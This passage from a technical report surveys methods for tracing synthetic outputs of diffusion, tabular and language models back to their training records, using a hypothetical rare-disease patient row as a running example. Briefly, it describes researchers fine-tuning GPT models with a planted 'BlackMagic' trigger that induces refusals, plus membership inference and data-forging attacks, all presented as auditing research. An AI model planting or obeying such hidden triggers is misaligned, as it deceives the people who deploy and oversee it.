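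Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues (2024), in *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, considered two other substitutes. One is the lower bound on the log-probability, which gives the noise levels different weights. The other is the probability of the particular path that led to the output, which an operator who saved every intermediate step can calculate by multiplying the steps' probabilities. (An exact log-probability is available for continuous data, but it describes the model's output only if sampling adds no fresh noise along the way.)

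Their influence functions were good at finding images whose removal raised the loss on a generated image, but poor at predicting the size of the change. The formula predicted changes in the lower bound better when it used the plain loss than when it used the bound itself. It also predicted too often that removing a group of images would lower the loss, whereas removal usually raised it.

They also found that, with enough training data, the log-probability of a generated image hardly changed, whichever half of the training images they removed. For an ordinary record from a large dataset, there may therefore be no particular training record for any method to find. A patient with a unique diagnosis could be an exception, but these experiments didn't look for such cases.

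### How the noise level distorts gradient scores

*Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended TracIn to diffusion models and applied it to one trained on 10,000 paintings. Training adds noise to each painting at randomly chosen levels, and the gradients tended to be larger at high noise levels. A painting that happened to get a high noise level could therefore seem influential for almost any output.

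To measure the distortion, they took 500 paintings with scores near zero for one output and recalculated each score at the noise level where that painting's gradient was largest. The paintings rose an average of 4,287 places in a ranking of 10,000 by size of influence.

They fixed this by dividing each gradient by its length. Suppose a synthetic record has the gradient (1, 0), record A has (0.9, 0.1) from a low noise level, and record B has (3, 9) from a high one. The dot products with the synthetic record's gradient are 0.9 for A and 3 for B, so B ranks first. After division by length, they are 0.99 and 0.32, and A correctly ranks first because its gradient points in nearly the same direction as the synthetic record's.

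Giving every record the same noise levels and draws also helps. Wu, Paschalidou and colleagues (2026) used both remedies on video models in *Motion Attribution for Video Generation* and found that a single noise level and draw, shared across clips, was stable enough for ranking them.

Dividing by length can remove useful information along with the distortion. Xie and colleagues note that outliers often have long gradients, and this can be informative. If the Marlbeck woman's record has a long gradient because her case is so unusual, the division removes that information.

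### Making the model forget the synthetic record

Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026) avoid gradient products with a method called MUCS, described in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*. They make the model unlearn the synthetic record and then check which training records it has become worse at. This takes one round of unlearning per synthetic record, instead of one per training record.

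The reversal might work because the influence formula gives the same value when the synthetic and training records swap places, if the target quantity is the synthetic record's loss. Serrà and colleagues acknowledge that the reversed test doesn't establish a causal link, and rely on earlier experiments in which the two directions were correlated.

The procedure has four steps.

1. Copy the model and continue training the copy on the real data, while pushing up its loss on the synthetic record. The real data help the copy keep its general abilities.
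2. Stop when the loss on the synthetic record reaches about 95% of an untrained model's loss.
3. Calculate each training record's loss under the original model (L₁) and under the copy (L₂), using the same 100 pairs of noise level and draw throughout.
4. Score the training record by the average of (L₂ − L₁) / (L₂ + L₁).

Because of the division in step 4, the same increase in loss produces a higher score for a record whose loss started lower. If unlearning raises one record's loss from 0.10 to 0.14 and another's from 0.50 to 0.54, their scores are 0.167 and 0.038, whereas subtraction alone would give both records 0.04.

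Serrà and colleagues tested MUCS on CIFAR-10 (small photographs), ArtBench-10 (paintings) and MS-COCO (captioned photographs). In each run, they generated 20 images, removed the top-ranked 2% of the training data for each, retrained the model and regenerated the images from the same starting noise. Regenerated images usually stay almost the same even after removing 40% of the training data at random, so a visible change suggests that the method found training images that mattered. The AUC in this test is the probability that removing a method's top-ranked images changes a generated image more than removing the same number at random.

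MUCS had a higher average AUC than the best earlier method on all three datasets: 0.897 versus 0.786 on CIFAR-10, 0.843 versus 0.762 on ArtBench-10, and 0.757 versus 0.720 on MS-COCO. Two older unlearning methods scored between 0.51 and 0.64. Using the same noise for the losses made the largest difference. With different noise draws, the AUC on MS-COCO fell from 0.757 to about 0.61.

These figures are for large groups of images. On CIFAR-10, 2% is 1,000 images, and the test removes the picks for all 20 outputs together. A high AUC therefore doesn't show that the top-ranked image had any effect by itself. The methods also disagree about which images matter. Serrà and colleagues found that hardly any pair shared more than 35% of their top picks.

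Some questions are about groups of training records, such as which hospitals in a network influenced a synthetic record. *GUDA* (2026) unlearns each group in advance, producing one altered model per group, so new samples require no further unlearning. For each generated sample, it compares the lower bound on the sample's log-probability under the full model and under each altered model.

### Comparing denoising directions

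At each step, the network's output amounts to a direction in which to move the noisy record to make it more probable. (The technical term is the *score*.) Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, argue that an explanation should measure changes in this direction, because it drives generation, while a change in loss need not change the output. For a synthetic record s and a training record z, they define

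discrepancy = average of ‖direction with z − direction without z‖²,

where both models start from the same noisy copy of s, and the average covers many noise levels and draws.

For example, when noise with a variance of 1 is added to the normal distribution fitted to 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the direction at a value v is (μ − v)/2, where μ is the mean. Removing the 10 moves the mean from 4 to 2.5, which changes the direction by 0.75 and gives a discrepancy of 0.56, the square of that change. Removing the 1 instead moves the mean to 4.75 and gives a discrepancy of 0.14. The 10 had made the generated value of 9 more probable, while the 1 had made it less probable. Squaring discards this difference, so a high discrepancy shows that a record influenced the output but not whether it made the output more or less probable.

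The researchers' method, TID, estimates the discrepancy without retraining. For each record, it takes the gradient of the summed network output and adjusts for curvature with K-FAC. It then multiplies the synthetic and training gradients, squares the result and averages over shared noise. It also normalises the gradients. The table shows average AUCs over six runs of the same kind of removal test. CLIP and DINO measure how similar two images are, and DAS is a gradient method from *Diffusion Attribution Score* (2024).

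| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.613 | 0.590 | 0.704 |
| DINO similarity | 0.631 | 0.567 | 0.731 |
| D-TRAK | 0.671 | 0.720 | 0.711 |
| DAS | 0.762 | 0.804 | 0.733 |
| MUCS | 0.870 | 0.850 | 0.738 |
| TID | 0.835 | 0.889 | 0.783 |
| TIDE | 0.858 | 0.850 | 0.748 |

TID did best on two of the three datasets. The small gaps between methods are weak evidence that one is better than another, since MUCS scored 0.897 on CIFAR-10 in its own paper but 0.870 in this comparison. On MS-COCO, even plain image similarity came close to most of the other methods.

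Variations on TID show which parts matter. Using the gradient of the training loss instead of the network's output lowered the AUC on CIFAR-10 from 0.835 to 0.757, using separate noise draws lowered it to 0.758, and restoring the gradients' lengths lowered it to 0.783. Adding the corrections that an exact derivation requires changed the AUC by less than 1%.

TID still has to process the training data again for every output. TIDE, the last row of the table, is a small network that learns to reproduce TID's rankings. It uses the diffusion model's internal activations to turn each image into a list of as few as 768 numbers, so that images with high TID scores for each other have similar lists. The operator computes the lists for the training data once. Attributing a new image then takes milliseconds, less time than generating it, and requires four to five orders of magnitude less computation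 than TID. But TIDE works only for the model and dataset it learned from, so a hospital that retrains its generator would also have to train a new TIDE.

### Following one property through the denoising steps

In a generated watercolour of a dog, one training image may have contributed the dog and another the style, and a single score per training image can't separate the two. *Attributing How, Not Just Which* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a method called CADT to trace one property at a time.

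To isolate colour in a generated red triangle, CADT passes the same noisy image through the network twice, once with the condition "red triangle" and once with "blue triangle". The difference between the internal activations is the model's response to the colour. CADT records the strength of this response and how its direction changes from one denoising step to the next, which together form the image's *response trajectory*. It does the same for every training image and ranks them by how closely their trajectories match that of the generated image. The trajectories don't predict what the triangle would have looked like if a given image had been left out of the training data.

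Zhang and colleagues trained a model on blue triangles, blue circles and red circles, and had it generate red triangles. CADT's top-ranked image had the right shape 91.2% of the time and the right colour 90.8% of the time. D-TRAK's top-ranked image almost always had the right colour but never the right shape.

However, this test checks only whether the top-ranked images share the property. A search of the image labels would score 100% without identifying any causes. In a harder test, some animal photographs were relabelled as plants before training. In the part of the test that looked for these mislabelled animals, they made up 38.3% of CADT's top five images for generated plants, compared with 35.7% for D-TRAK. Comparing the same trajectories by plain cosine similarity gave 52.5%, so CADT's own comparison, which adjusts for variation across the training data, made this result worse.

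The premise behind the method has better support. Zhang and colleagues found 12 pairs of butterfly photographs with nearly equal Concept-TRAK scores for the same output. The internal responses differed more between the two photographs in a pair (median distance 0.656) than between repeated noise draws for the same photograph (0.451), so photographs with nearly equal scores can produce different responses. Removing CADT's top-ranked images and retraining also changed the model more than removing random images did, but that doesn't show that the top-ranked images affected the property under investigation.

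### What would carry over to tables

TabDDPM treats numerical fields much as image models treat pixels, so the methods above should apply to age and income with little change. Diagnosis is a category, so it can't be moved up or down like a number. TID's formula would therefore need a different measure of change for this field, based on the probabilities of the possible diagnoses.

An investigator who wants to explain a rare diagnosis should follow that diagnosis's own log-probability. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, is a natural choice, but it can be small in the cases that raise suspicion. Suppose that at one step the Marlbeck woman's record raises the probability of Addison's disease from 0.00005 to 0.0002, and the probabilities of the other diagnoses fall in proportion. The divergence is 0.00013. A record that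 raises the probability of hypertension from 0.19 to 0.20 gives 0.00032, more than twice as much. The log-probability of Addison's disease changes by 1.4 in the first case and by about 0.01 in the second.

The probability of the saved path may suit tables better than images. TabDDPM draws each field separately within a step, so the path's log-probability is a sum of one term per field, and an investigator could differentiate the term for the diagnosis alone. The result would still explain only this path, even though other paths could have produced the same row.

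MUCS needs only a loss, which TabDDPM has for both numerical and categorical fields. But the two kinds of loss are on different scales, so one field could dominate a single total. MUCS also skips the last 30% of the denoising schedule, because those steps mainly settle small details and textures in an image. In a table, small details may include the last digits of an income, which could be the best evidence of copying.

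CADT requires a model that accepts the property as a condition. For example, one could compare Addison's disease with hypertension at the same noisy row if the generator takes the diagnosis as a condition, but not if it produces the diagnosis as another output.

The removal test would need a measure of similarity between rows instead of CLIP and DINO. It would also require evidence that a retrained tabular model produces nearly the same row from the same noise. Otherwise, a change in the row could not be attributed to the removed records.

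There is some evidence that a tabular diffusion model's losses can reveal whether a row was in its training data. The strongest attack that Zamanlooy and colleagues used collects a row's losses over many noise levels and noise draws, and trains a classifier to recognise training rows from these losses. But this kind of attack, called membership inference, doesn't show which synthetic rows a training row affected.

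No published study appears to trace individual synthetic table rows to the training rows responsible for them, so the accuracy of TID, MUCS and CADT on patient files or bank transactions is unknown. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) deals with the reverse problem of tracing the behaviour of models for tables to the synthetic data they learned from.

*A Closer Look on Memorization in Tabular Diffusion Model* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest work, and counts how many synthetic rows resemble each training row. It flags a synthetic row as a replica if its nearest training row is less than a third as far away as the second nearest. The choice of distance also matters here. *Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models for Tabular Data* (2024) replaced the distance used for images with one that combines numerical and categorical fields.

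A few training rows accounted for a large share of the replicas. To test their effect, Fang, Jiang and colleagues removed them from the Adult census table and retrained TabDDPM. Before the removal, the rule flagged 31.3% of the synthetic rows.

| Share of training rows removed | Flagged after random removal | Flagged after removing the most-replicated rows |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 31.8% | 26.1% |
| 10% | 26.4% | 19.4% |
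| 20% | 27.6% | 19.9% |

Targeted removal worked better than random removal every time. But random removal of 10% of the rows also cut the figure by five points, more than random removal of 20% did, so some of the variation probably comes from retraining. The experiment also measured only the effect of removing thousands of rows together.

For a single row, the rule can't show whether the row was copied or only looks copied. If the Marlbeck row's two nearest training records are 0.075 and 1.004 away, the ratio of those distances is 0.07 and the rule flags the row. It would flag the row even if it weren't a copy, because a rare patient's record has no close neighbours in the table, which makes the second distance large.

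### Autoencoders and adversarial networks

Synthetic tables also come from TVAE, an autoencoder, and CTGAN, an adversarial network. Research on tracing the output of such models is older and sparser than the research on diffusion models. Xie and colleagues cite two works from 2021, one by Kong and Chaudhuri on autoencoders and one by Terashita and colleagues on adversarial networks. Autoencoders are easier to trace because gradient methods can use their training loss directly. In a basic adversarial network, the generator receives information about the training data only through the critic, so estimating the effect of removing a record means accounting for changes in both networks and their effects on each other.

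*GMValuator* (2023) avoids this difficulty by matching generated images to similar training images, with an adjustment for image quality. It needs no retraining and works with any type of generator, but it measures how similar a training image is to the generated one rather than how much it influenced the result.

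## Tracing influence without access to the model's weights

Gradient methods need the model's weights, and many investigators don't have them. A hospital that bought its generator from a vendor may have every training record but be able to reach the model only through a web interface, or not at all if the vendor has deleted it. The holdout test still works here, but only for groups of matches. To score individual training records, the hospital can train a substitute model, make small changes to the real model through its interface, or search the training data for the synthetic record's text.

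### Substitute models

Zhang, Deng and colleagues describe five situations in which an investigator has all the training data but not the trained model.

| What else the investigator has | Example | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| The type of model, and queries | GPT-3 | Train a substitute of the same type, perhaps making it imitate the real model's answers |
| The type of model only | A model described in a blog post | Train a substitute of the same type |
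| Queries only | The music service Suno | Guess the type, and perhaps imitate the answers |
| Nothing | A company's internal risk model | Guess the type |
| The full design, but no trained model | A large model before training | Use an untrained model, or one with only general training |

In each case, the investigator calculates attribution scores on the stand-in and treats them as estimates for the real model. To test the estimates, Zhang, Deng and colleagues retrained the real model on 50 random subsets of the training data. They then added up the stand-in's scores for the records in each subset. The *linear datamodeling score* (LDS) is the rank correlation between these totals and the retrained models' outputs. It is 1 if the totals put the 50 models in the right order, and about 0 if they do no better than chance.

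| Real model | Substitute | Size relative to the real model | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 (images) | Same design | 1 | 0.32 |
| | Same design, narrower layers | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| | ResNet-18 | 2.3 | 0.10 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Music Transformer, 6 layers | Same design | 1 | 0.46 |
| | 3 layers | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| | 9 layers | 1.5 | 0.29 |
| GPT-2 (text) | Same design | 1 | 0.17 |
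| | DistilGPT2 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| | TinyStories-GPT2-3M | 0.03 | 0.10 |

The best substitutes did almost as well as a copy of the real design, but even the copy scored only 0.17 to 0.46. Zhang, Deng and colleagues conclude that a substitute should belong to the same family as the real model, but their figures suggest that this isn't enough. ResNet-18 belongs to the same family as ResNet-9, yet it scored lower than a plain convolutional network without the family's shortcuts between layers (0.14). An investigator who knew only that the real model was "a ResNet" could easily have chosen ResNet-18.

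Training the substitute to imitate the real model's answers raised the score only slightly, from 0.099 to 0.105 for ResNet-18 and from 0.165 to 0.168 for DistilGPT2. Two models can give similar answers and still have very different gradients.

Gradients from GPT-2 before it was fine-tuned on the test data gave an LDS of 0.18, compared with 0.16 afterwards. Using the model before fine-tuning saves computing, but the result makes it harder to use these scores to tell whether a generator learned from one patient. A model that never saw her record can't have memorised it, so the score probably reflects something more general, such as which records resemble each other. The test also removes many records at once, so it gives little evidence of how accurate any single record's score is.

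Much smaller substitutes can work if the design stays the same. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) varied the width of image classifiers trained on ImageNet. The LDS fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 with substitutes up to 1,000 times smaller than the real model. The paper also trained language models of several sizes on ten different datasets. The choice of dataset generally affected models with 57 million weights much as it affected models with 760 million, although the smaller models took 175 times less computing to train. The smallest models, which took 370 times less, poorly predicted the effects on the largest models in two of the six tests.

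None of these experiments used a model that generates tables. A hospital that knows its vendor used CTGAN could still train two CTGANs of its own, one with the record of the real woman from Marlbeck and one without it. Comparing them would show how much a generator of that type tends to depend on her record, but the vendor's model may have depended on it more or less.

### Disturbing the model through its interface

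If the interface allows fine-tuning, the investigator can experiment on the real model. *DAUNCE* (Pan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) makes many slightly altered versions of a model and observes which records' losses rise and fall together. If a training record and a synthetic record depend on the same parts of the model, an alteration that makes one less probable should also make the other less probable.

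1. Draw a random subset of the training records.
2. Train a copy of the model a little further on that subset. With access to the weights, the program also adds a random push towards or away from each record.
3. Repeat until there are K altered copies.
4. Record the loss (minus the log-probability) of the synthetic record and of every training record under each copy.
5. Score each training record by the covariance between its losses and those of the synthetic record.

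For a training record z and a synthetic record s, the score is

covariance = 1/(K − 1) × Σₖ (Lₖ(z) − mean L(z)) × (Lₖ(s) − mean L(s)),

where Lₖ is the loss under copy k. The invented losses below come from five copies of the generator that produced the Marlbeck row.

| Copy | Marlbeck row | Real woman from Marlbeck | Man from another town |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.0 | 26.6 | 25.2 |
| 2 | 29.6 | 27.3 | 25.1 |
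| 3 | 29.2 | 26.9 | 24.7 |
| 4 | 29.8 | 27.7 | 24.9 |
| 5 | 28.9 | 26.5 | 25.1 |
| Mean | 29.3 | 27.0 | 25.0 |

For the woman, the products of the deviations are 0.12, 0.09, 0.01, 0.35 and 0.20. They add up to 0.77, and dividing by 4 gives a covariance of 0.19. For the man, the products add up to −0.09, which gives a covariance of −0.02. The woman's record is therefore the better candidate.

Pan and colleagues show that the covariance is approximately proportional to the influence function's estimate, because the random pushes move the weights furthest where the training data barely constrain them. The covariance has the opposite sign to the removal effects given earlier, so a positive value means that the training record supported the synthetic one. Like the further training that Wei and colleagues recommend, the method measures only how sensitive the finished model is to a record.

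Without the weights, the investigator can't add the random pushes, so the variation has to come from the random subsets. If the interface doesn't allow fine-tuning either, Pan and colleagues alter the model's behaviour with prompts. A program searches for 50-token prompts that make the subset more probable, and each prompt it finds serves as one altered copy of the model. Both versions need an interface that returns probabilities, not just finished records.

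Daunce had an LDS of 0.124 on small photographs, with full access to the weights and 200 copies. Replacing covariance with correlation, which stops records with widely varying losses from dominating the ranking, raised the score to 0.130, about as good as EK-FAC influence functions. Pan and colleagues report only a slight drop without the weights. More copies improve the ranking at first, but the curve they fitted to the results levels off at about 0.16.

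They also tried the method on three of OpenAI's GPT models. They fine-tuned each one on 5,000 multiple-choice questions, including 500 planted ones that contained the word "BlackMagic" and had a refusal as the answer. When a new question with that word triggered a refusal, the top-ranked training examples consistently included planted ones. This shows that the method can run on a commercial model, but it is a weak test of accuracy because one training example in ten was planted and a search for "BlackMagic" would have found them all. The test also traced refusals only to the researchers' own examples, not to OpenAI's training data.

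The GPT test took 50 fine-tuning jobs per model, each with 512 examples. Scoring all 5,000 training examples under each of the 50 resulting copies takes another 250,000 loss queries. Explaining each additional output then takes only 50 more. The prompt version replaces the fine-tuning jobs with at least half a million queries, because each search goes through its 512 examples 20 times.

With only 50 copies and 5,000 candidate examples, the highest correlation would be about 0.5 by chance even if none of the examples had any connection with the output. An investigator should therefore check whether the top-ranked records still rank highest with a fresh set of copies.

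### Searching an open training corpus

When the training data are public, the quickest approach is to search them for the generated text. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo language models, whose training data are public. The system searches 3.2 billion documents, containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

1. The system finds every stretch of the output that appears word for word in the training data and isn't part of a longer match. Stretches can't run past the end of a sentence.
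2. It multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest products, which tend to be long or contain unusual words. An output of 458 tokens keeps at most 23.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. It merges overlapping stretches and passages from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, using the prompt and the output as the query.

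The search is fast because the system sorts every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows it. Finding a phrase is then like looking up a word in a dictionary, and the entries on either side show the longest match. Retrieving the documents for one output took 4.46 seconds on average.

A match proves that a document in the training data contains those words. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn that it doesn't show that the document caused the output or that the output is true. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested causation in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025). They collected 50-token passages from the training data that a model could complete word for word from the first half, deleted every exact copy, and retrained the model from scratch. It still completed about 40% of them. Stricter filters that also removed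 partial copies reduced this to about 1%. Some of the passages the model still completed had near-duplicates or overlapping fragments elsewhere in the data, while others followed a predictable pattern, such as counting.

A search can also miss the real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace worked well on seven-token pieces of code but failed to trace pieces longer than 15 tokens to their source once the variables had been renamed. Each new name splits a long match into short ones that many documents share. A synthetic patient note that copies a real one but changes the age and town would cause the same problem.

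Searching by meaning can find a source even when the wording has changed, but it can also mistake a text on a similar topic for the source. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) trained nine language models on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles, asked them questions about the articles, and tested how well search methods could find the source of each answer. The candidate sources included decoys that kept an article's topic and style but left out or altered the facts needed for the answer. The best of eleven standard search methods placed a correct source in the top ten for 37.3% of answers. A ranking model trained on answers with known sources reached 52.2%, but it could also use the language model's internal activations, which an outsider wouldn't have.

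Text search can't substitute for gradient methods either. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared twelve ways of scoring training examples on seven language models. It tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two examples another method would rank higher. Between text-overlap and gradient methods, the predictions were right at most 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper didn't test which method was right, so the disagreement alone is no reason to trust the gradient methods.

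### When the training data are secret

All these approaches need a list of candidate records. If the operator keeps the training data secret, querying the model cannot replace that list, because two training sets that produce the same model also produce the same answers to every query.

Different training sets can produce the same model, as the normal distribution used earlier to check the influence formula shows. Training it on 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 gave a mean of 4. Training it on 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 gives the same mean, so the model is just as likely to generate a 9. Removing the 10 from the first set lowers the log-density of the 9 by 8.6, while removing any one record from the second set lowers it by at most 2.6. The mean is the model's only weight, so nobody could tell from the outputs or the weights which set the model had learned from.

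*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) proves more generally that two datasets can produce exactly the same set of models if every training step on either one has an exact equivalent on the other. Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023) studied neural networks in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* They found that for at least 98.8% of the records in one image dataset and 87.8% in another, training without the disputed record could plausibly have produced nearly the same model. This was not true of outliers.

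The inexact match matters if an auditor can inspect a complete training log. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) showed that existing methods for constructing such an alternative history leave errors far larger than ordinary rounding differences, so an auditor can detect them by repeating the calculations. They suspect that finding an exact alternative made of valid records may be computationally infeasible. An outsider who sees only synthetic records cannot do this check because they don't have the log.

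A model's outputs alone can rule out some training sets. If a generator can produce only diagnoses from its training table, a row with Addison's disease shows that the table contained at least one case, but not whose it was. A patient who suspects that the case was hers can run a membership inference test on her own record. The test would have a known false-alarm rate if the hospital had put random digits in her record before training, as Zhang, Das and colleagues suggest. Even then, it couldn't show that the Addison's row depended on her record.

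Cost is also an obstacle. For a hospital with 50,000 candidate records, running Daunce with 50 copies would take 2.5 million loss queries. An investigator with a larger budget could run those queries, or retrain without each record in turn, but still couldn't recover a deleted model or obtain a secret list of records. Disclosure rules may help with the list. Zhang, Deng and colleagues point to the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, but a summary of sources wouldn't give an investigator the individual records to score.

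## Changing the prompt to see what the output depended on

Some kinds of explanation are possible even when the training data are secret, because whoever runs the generator can usually see the prompt and change it. The prompt may be a written instruction, a schema that lists the fields and their permitted values, a condition such as "diagnosis = Addison's disease", or a set of example records. The person running the generator can change any of these and run it again without access to its weights and without retraining it.

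Suppose a language model produced the Marlbeck row from this 15-word instruction: "Write one realistic but unusual patient record for a woman living in a small town." The investigator wants to know which words led the model to combine a rare disease with a small town.

### Counterfactual explanations and their four obstacles

Goethals and colleagues start from the original definition of a counterfactual explanation, which Martens and Provost proposed in 2014 for programs that classify documents. Under this definition, an explanation is a set of parts of the input whose removal changes the output, when removing only some of them would not. If a prompt asks for an "unusual" patient with a "rare" disease, removing either word alone might change nothing. If removing both changes the output, the explanation is the pair. Later definitions, such as the one behind the loan example, also allow other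 edits.

Goethals and colleagues name four obstacles to using either definition on a generator. The first is that the output is large, so they reduce it to a single score with the classifier described earlier. The second is that most existing methods treat the input as an unordered collection of features, although the order of words in a prompt matters. Goethals and colleagues therefore keep the prompt in order and hide words, sentences or whole documents within it.

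The third obstacle is choosing what to replace a word with. Deleting "small" from the hospital's prompt leaves a request about a town of any size, while replacing it with "large" makes the request about a large one, so the two edits can give different explanations. Goethals and colleagues replace the hidden words with underscores, which signal to the model that something is missing.

The last obstacle is randomness. They handle it by running each version of the prompt several times and checking whether an aggregate, such as the average score, crosses a threshold. For example, they asked GPT-2, an early language model, 100 times for a "horrible" short story about a dog, and the average sentiment was negative. Without "horrible" it was positive, so the word explains the negative average. Many of the stories written without the word were still negative, though, so removing it would not have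 met a stricter target, such as almost no very negative stories.

### The PCE-1 algorithm

Goethals and colleagues call the results prompt-counterfactual explanations, and their search algorithm PCE-1.

1. The program runs the full prompt several times and scores the outputs. If the aggregate doesn't exceed the threshold, there is nothing to explain and the program stops.
2. It masks each part of the prompt in turn and repeats the runs.
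3. It accepts every part whose masking brings the aggregate below the threshold.
4. It combines the remaining parts into sets and tests the smallest sets first. When it accepts a set, it discards all larger sets that contain it.
5. It stops after five explanations or 60 seconds.

The hospital's full prompt might produce 10 records, 8 of which combine a rare disease with a small town. If only 1 of 10 does so after the word "unusual" is masked in the prompt, the program accepts "unusual" as an explanation.

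Goethals and colleagues tried PCE-1 on LLaMA 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and OLMo 2 (1 billion). In the last two rows of the table, the LLaMA figure comes first.

| | Political leaning | Toxicity | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | News headlines | Unfinished sentences | Long story prompts |
| Parts masked | Words | Words | Sentences |
| Runs per version | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Threshold | 5 right-leaning articles | 5 toxic outputs | Average negativity of 0 |
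| Explanations per prompt | 3.06 / 4.77 | 5.00 / 4.43 | 2.47 / 2.40 |
| Parts per explanation | 1.12 / 1.04 | 1.08 / 1.15 | 2.16 / 2.22 |

The political study provides the best evidence that the words identified in explanations influenced the output. Goethals and colleagues took the 20 words that appeared most consistently in explanations and looked for them in headlines they had not yet analysed. OLMo wrote right-leaning articles for 49.8% of the 100 headlines richest in these words, compared with 38.3% of 100 random headlines. Replacing the words with synonyms lowered the share from 49.8% to 31.4%. Because this is below the share for random headlines, some of the drop may come from the rewording itself. The researchers could have measured that effect by replacing other words in the same headlines.

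The other two studies give weaker evidence on this point. New prompts built around words from the toxicity explanations produced toxic output 3.0% of the time, compared with 2.3% for prompts built around words from the toxic prompts in general. With about 100 samples of each kind, chance could easily produce this difference. In the sentiment study, paraphrasing the sentences PCE-1 selected reduced average negativity from 0.39 to 0.28, but paraphrasing randomly chosen sentences reduced it to 0.31.

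Some explanations are also hard to believe. Both models wrote right-leaning articles in 8 of 10 runs for a headline about RFK Jr. challenging Trump to a debate. For OLMo, masking "Trump" reduced the count to 0, and even masking the word "to" reduced it to 1. A drop that large is unlikely to be chance. More likely, the underscores themselves disturbed the small model, which would make almost any word look important.

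### How often chance produces an explanation

With few runs, PCE-1 will also accept words that have no effect. If masking a word leaves the true rate at q, the chance that fewer than t of n runs show the property is

P(false explanation) = Σ (n choose i) × qⁱ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to t − 1.

Suppose the true rate for the hospital's prompt is 60% and none of its 15 words makes any difference.

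| Runs per version | Accepted if fewer than | Chance of accepting one given word | Chance of accepting at least one of 15 | Expected number accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 17% | 93% | 2.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 2% | 22% | 0.25 |

With 10 runs, the investigator would almost certainly get at least one explanation by chance, and probably two or three. The program then moves on to pairs of words. The 15 words form 105 pairs, so chance results could fill all five places. The risk is much smaller when the property is more common. At a true rate of 80%, the chance of accepting at least one of the 15 words is 9%.

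A second round of testing removes most of the false explanations. If the investigator tests all the words with 10 runs each and then retests the accepted ones with 100 fresh runs each, the chance that any useless word passes both rounds is about 4%. This takes around 400 runs on average, compared with 1,500 for testing every word 100 times.

More runs don't help much if the original rate is close to the threshold. One prompt in the toxicity study gave 6 toxic outputs in 100 with OLMo. If masking a word left the true rate at 6%, the count would still fall below 5 in 28% of cases. (The five explanations reported for that prompt had counts of 0 or 1, which are harder to put down to chance.)

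PCE-1 can't explain what a model does by default. If the model names Marlbeck in most records whatever the prompt, masking won't lower the rate, so the search will find nothing. Goethals and colleagues point out that this failure suggests the cause lies in the model. The method also needs a property that is common under the original prompt, which rules out a diagnosis that appears in 2 of 10,000 records. Because the method explains a rate, finding out whether this particular record would have changed requires holding the sampling noise fixed.

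### Conditions and schemas

A condition has only a few parts, so it is easier to test than an instruction. If the Marlbeck row came from CTGAN with the diagnosis fixed as Addison's disease, the investigator can generate more rows with and without that condition and count how often the town appears. If Marlbeck appears in 60% of the rows with the condition and 0.4% of those without it, the condition explains why the town appeared. The investigator would also have reason to suspect that the model learned about the disease from very few patients.

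Changing the schema can give trivial results. If software restricts the model to a list of permitted diagnoses, deleting Addison's disease from the list reduces its rate to zero, regardless of why the model had chosen it. Deleting a different entry, or an unrelated field, is more informative.

Column names alone can account for a lot of the output. Fang, Liu and colleagues gave a language model the column names from a California housing table but no example rows, and it generated 2,000 locations in a plausible pattern. Adding randomly chosen real rows to the prompt brought the pattern closer to the real one, but the model's own tendencies still dominated. When all the examples came from a narrow range of latitude and longitude, the output closely followed that range.

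### What example records contribute

Fang, Liu and colleagues describe the output as a mixture,

p(output) = λ × p(model alone) + (1 − λ) × p(examples),

where λ is the weight of the model's own tendencies, and they expect λ to be close to 1 in practice. Suppose λ is 0.9, the model alone would give Addison's disease to 0.02% of patients, and 1 of the 40 example records has it. The rate in the output is then 0.9 × 0.0002 + 0.1 × 0.025 = 0.27%. Without that example it would be 0.018%, about 15 times lower. For hypertension, with a rate of 20% both in the model alone and among the examples, removing one example with the diagnosis lowers the rate only from 20% to 19.8%. A single example can therefore matter greatly for a rare value and hardly at all for a common one.

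Taken literally, the formula implies that one row in ten is an exact copy of an example. *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation* uses a looser version in which the model transforms the examples before mixing them in. The paper also notes that adding examples changes the output even when they contain nothing new, because they make the prompt longer and change its format. Its baseline prompt therefore contains the same number of examples, taken from records the model generated when it was given none. An investigator can do this on a smaller scale by replacing the suspicious example with a record generated the same way, which keeps the prompt's length and layout the same.

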